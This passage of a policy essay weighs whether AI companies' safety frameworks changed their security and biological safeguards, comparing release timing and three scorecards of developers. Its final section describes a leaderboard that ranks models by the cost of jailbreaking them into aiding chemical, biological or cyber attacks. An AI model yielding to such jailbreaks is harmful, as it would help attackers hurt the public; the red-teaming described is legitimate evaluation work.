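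The later dates also have a common cause. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that recur across the policies, such as conditions for halting development and plans for oversight, but notes that each policy takes its own approach. METR had promoted the idea of such policies to companies, so some of the resemblance may come from shared advice.

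Even with better dates, five companies are too few to show whether frameworks have an effect. If frameworks had no effect and the companies improved at random, Anthropic would still show the largest improvement one time in five.

As of June 2026, the developers that had never published a framework included DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and Mistral, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce risks from powerful technologies. Mistral is the most interesting case because it signed the Seoul promise and then published no framework. But all four release the weights of many of their models, and three answer to Chinese regulators, so they are a poor guide to what Anthropic would be like without an RSP.

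A framework's publication date is also weak evidence of when it started to affect anyone's work. The Future of Life Institute asked companies how much of their framework they had implemented. Google DeepMind said it had fully implemented everything its policy required for the risks it had detected. Anthropic and Meta said they had substantially implemented their frameworks. OpenAI, whose framework was more than two years old, said implementation was in progress. A company with an undemanding framework can finish sooner, so these answers don't show that OpenAI was furthest behind.

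### Google's head start

Google had a large security organisation long before it had an AI safety framework. In January 2010 it disclosed that attackers in China had broken into its systems and stolen intellectual property. It then redesigned its internal systems so that connecting from the office network no longer gave anyone automatic access, and in 2014 it set up Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software. Google's history suggests that a company with a valuable business can build strong security after an attack, even without a safety framework.

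Google DeepMind also did well on published policies before it had a framework. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence gave it 75% for its safety policies, and it lost most of the remaining points because it had no framework. Meta scored 48% and lost points mainly on security.

Google DeepMind's framework may have required little new security when it was published. The current version recommends "SL2+" security for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks. Google had probably passed SL2, the second-lowest of RAND's five levels, years before it published the framework. A difference-in-differences study would then find that the framework had little effect, which would be correct for Google but would poorly predict the effect of Anthropic's framework.

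Anthropic was two years old when it wrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. It might have built good security eventually for the same reasons Google did, but Google took many years, and Anthropic's claim is mainly about speed.

### Why biological safeguards arrived together

Anthropic switched on its weapons filters in May 2025. In July OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent with extra biological safeguards, after deciding as a precaution to treat it as "High" level under its framework. In August Google reported that a new Gemini model had reached an early-warning threshold for weapons of mass destruction, and xAI published a framework that included filters on requests and answers.

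Better models are the simplest explanation for the timing. The leading developers were training models of similar ability, so at about the same time, several of them could no longer use tests to rule out that their models would give serious help with weapons. OpenAI had said in February 2025, three months before Anthropic's launch, that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, so it didn't need Anthropic's example to anticipate the problem.

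Anthropic's example could still have affected what rivals built. After Anthropic published its classifier research in January 2025, rivals could copy the method and could no longer easily argue that such filters were impractical. But OpenAI launched its safeguards only two months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, so it had probably started work on them before the activation.

The companies' own frameworks are harder to assess. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards once a model reaches "High", and the company cited that level when it launched them, which fits the forcing-function claim. xAI fits the claim less well, because the Future of Life Institute found that its framework didn't link its safeguards to its danger thresholds. The timing doesn't show whether the frameworks prompted the safeguards, because a threshold-based framework takes effect when a model becomes dangerous, and a worried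 company without a framework would act then too. The EU's rules for general-purpose models also began to apply that August, which gave every developer another reason to act that summer.

The best test would be to look at a company with an equally capable model and no framework. DeepSeek came closest in early 2025, but it released its model's weights. Anyone running the model could have removed a filter, so DeepSeek had little reason to build one, regardless of its policy.

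Based on the evidence, I think new capabilities best explain the date. Frameworks and Anthropic's research more likely influenced how thorough the response was and what form it took.

### Three scorecards

A good comparison needs someone to measure every developer in the same way, more than once. Three organisations have come close to doing this.

The AI Safety Index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The indicators closest to security and safeguards cover bug bounties, protection against users who retrain a model to remove its safeguards, monitoring of models inside the company, and "risk treatment" (the measures a company uses to contain its risks). Seven outside experts grade the areas they know and can weight the indicators as they like. They use public documents, test results and a survey that five of the nine answered.

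*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at Stanford and other universities, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. These include whether a company describes its measures against theft of its models, and whether it explains its safeguards and how well they work.

SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates the frameworks themselves. Its 65 criteria cover how a company identifies risks, sets thresholds, chooses protections and assigns responsibility. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) explains that a company gets 0% on a criterion its framework doesn't mention and 100% for exemplary implementation.

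| Developer | AI Safety Index, December 2025 and July 2026 | Its grade for frameworks, July 2026 | Transparency Index, 2024 and 2025 (out of 100) | SaferAI, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+, C+ | B- | 51, 46 | 35% |
| OpenAI | C+, C | C+ | 49, 35 | 33% |
| Google or Google DeepMind | C, C | C | 47, 41 | 20% |
| Meta | D, D+ | C- | 60, 31 | 22% |
| xAI | D, F | D | Not rated, 14 | 18% |

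SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the scores in the table describe frameworks that most of these companies have since revised.

Anthropic leads in every column except the 2024 transparency scores, where Meta came first. Meta had no safety framework at that point, but it was releasing its model weights. Releasing weights earns credit for transparency and makes it pointless to protect them, so a developer can score high on transparency while spending little on security.

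Anthropic's lead in the other columns is less impressive than three separate results would be, because the Future of Life Institute took its framework indicators from SaferAI and used SaferAI's evidence as a reference, although its own reviewers did the grading. None of the scorecards includes a measurement of Anthropic from before its RSP. The Transparency Index first appeared in October 2023, a month after the RSP, and the other two started a year later.

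### Credit for disclosure

A company can raise its transparency score by publishing more about what it already does. For example, it could gain a point for describing its existing protection against theft without improving that protection. Between 2023 and 2024, the eight developers rated in both years gained an average of 19 points on the Transparency Index, according to Stanford CRFM, which runs it. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2025) reports that much of the rise came from disclosures made during the scoring process. Developers disclosed previously unpublished information relevant to an average of 16.6 indicators each.

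The researchers would reply that they were measuring transparency, and that disclosure is the improvement they want. They also think the index probably helped increase disclosure. Like Anthropic, they are claiming a forcing function, but their evidence is better in one respect, because companies disclosed new information in response to being scored. But OpenAI gained only one point, so the pressure didn't affect every company equally.

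By 2025 the average score had fallen from 58 to about 40. Companies may have become more secretive, but Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers had also added indicators, made several existing ones stricter, and changed which companies they rated. Meta's drop from 60 to 31 therefore doesn't show that it withdrew half of what it used to disclose, let alone that it cut its spending on safeguards.

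The AI Safety Index rewards disclosure more directly, because one of its indicators is whether a company completed the institute's own survey. For the first time since the first edition, xAI didn't return the survey, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. Meta did return it and rose from sixth to fourth. The survey can't explain the whole change. The institute had also added indicators on serious incidents and military use, and xAI failed the area that contains them, partly because of reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images, including images of minors. Neither reason has much to do with whether xAI protects its weights better or worse than it did in 2025.

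Small changes in grade can be even less informative. OpenAI's overall score was 2.28, just under the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the index's text still calls it a C+ in one place. The overall score is the average of six area scores, so scoring about 0.12 higher in any one area would have kept OpenAI's grade from falling.

Over a longer period the grades have improved. In the 2024 first edition, Anthropic got a C, Meta failed, and the other four companies got a D+ or lower, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. Some of that improvement may reflect work on safeguards, but the companies had also published far more for reviewers to read by 2026.

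### Credit for promises

SaferAI's rating of Anthropic fell between October 2024 and July 2025. Anthropic's protections almost certainly got stronger over the same period, as it finished its weapons filters, activated ASL-3 and introduced its bandwidth limits. A change in SaferAI's criteria could explain some of the drop. But SaferAI was rating policy text, and Anthropic also narrowed its security standard in May 2025, so a lower rating could be justified.

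Someone who scored only the text of the ASL-3 standard would give Anthropic no credit for its bandwidth limits, which the standard doesn't mention. A rival could score well by promising such limits, even if it never installed them.

SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said Google scored comparatively low, despite some good safety research, because it makes few solid commitments in its policies. There is a reasonable case for scoring commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) applies 65 criteria to 12 companies and builds on work by Campos and colleagues. It borrows its standards from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, on the grounds that the public may expect similar assurance from AI companies. An aviation regulator would worry about an airline that maintained its planes well but wouldn't commit to a maintenance schedule, though it would also inspect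 the planes.

The AI Safety Index has a similar problem with risk treatment. By definition, the indicator covers what a company has implemented, but the evidence reviewers received consists largely of summaries of the frameworks. Google DeepMind, for example, got credit for matching its danger thresholds to RAND's security levels. The match shows only how secure Google thinks a model should be. The framework also adopts RAND's general goals rather than the specific measures RAND lists for each level.

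The reviewers considered more than whether a company had a published framework. xAI got a D for its framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no framework but still got a D-, partly because they have dedicated safety teams. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their promises to pause, and Axios used this criticism as the headline of *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A weaker promise is a fair reason for a lower grade, but if Karnofsky is right that the promise to pause did little to motivate Anthropic's staff, Anthropic's grade could fall without any change in their work.

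The Future of Life Institute acknowledges most of these limits. It says it "cannot assess critical practices such as cybersecurity investments to protect model weights", because companies rarely disclose them, and that it has to assume official reports are true. It also finds it hard to tell a company with poor safety from one that says little. It asked companies in its survey how many technical staff work on safety research, and only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". The institute says it aims to make practices comparable and so put reputational pressure on companies to improve, which a scorecard can do even if it measures investment badly.

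### Testing the models instead

Attacking every company's models in the same way avoids relying on what companies write. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI launched a ranking of four leading models by how much it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak each one into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the testers attacked all four under identical conditions. A company can't improve its position by publishing a longer policy, but it might by training its filters on the testers' known attacks.

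The ranking doesn't measure protection against theft, and it started too late to test any of these developers before they had frameworks. California now requires large developers to publish a framework, so researchers won't find many new companies without one to use as a comparison. They could still compare developers that revise their frameworks with those that don't. If one developer tightened its rules on biological misuse and three others didn't change theirs, repeated tests could show whether the cost of jailbreaking then rose faster for the first developer's models than for the others.
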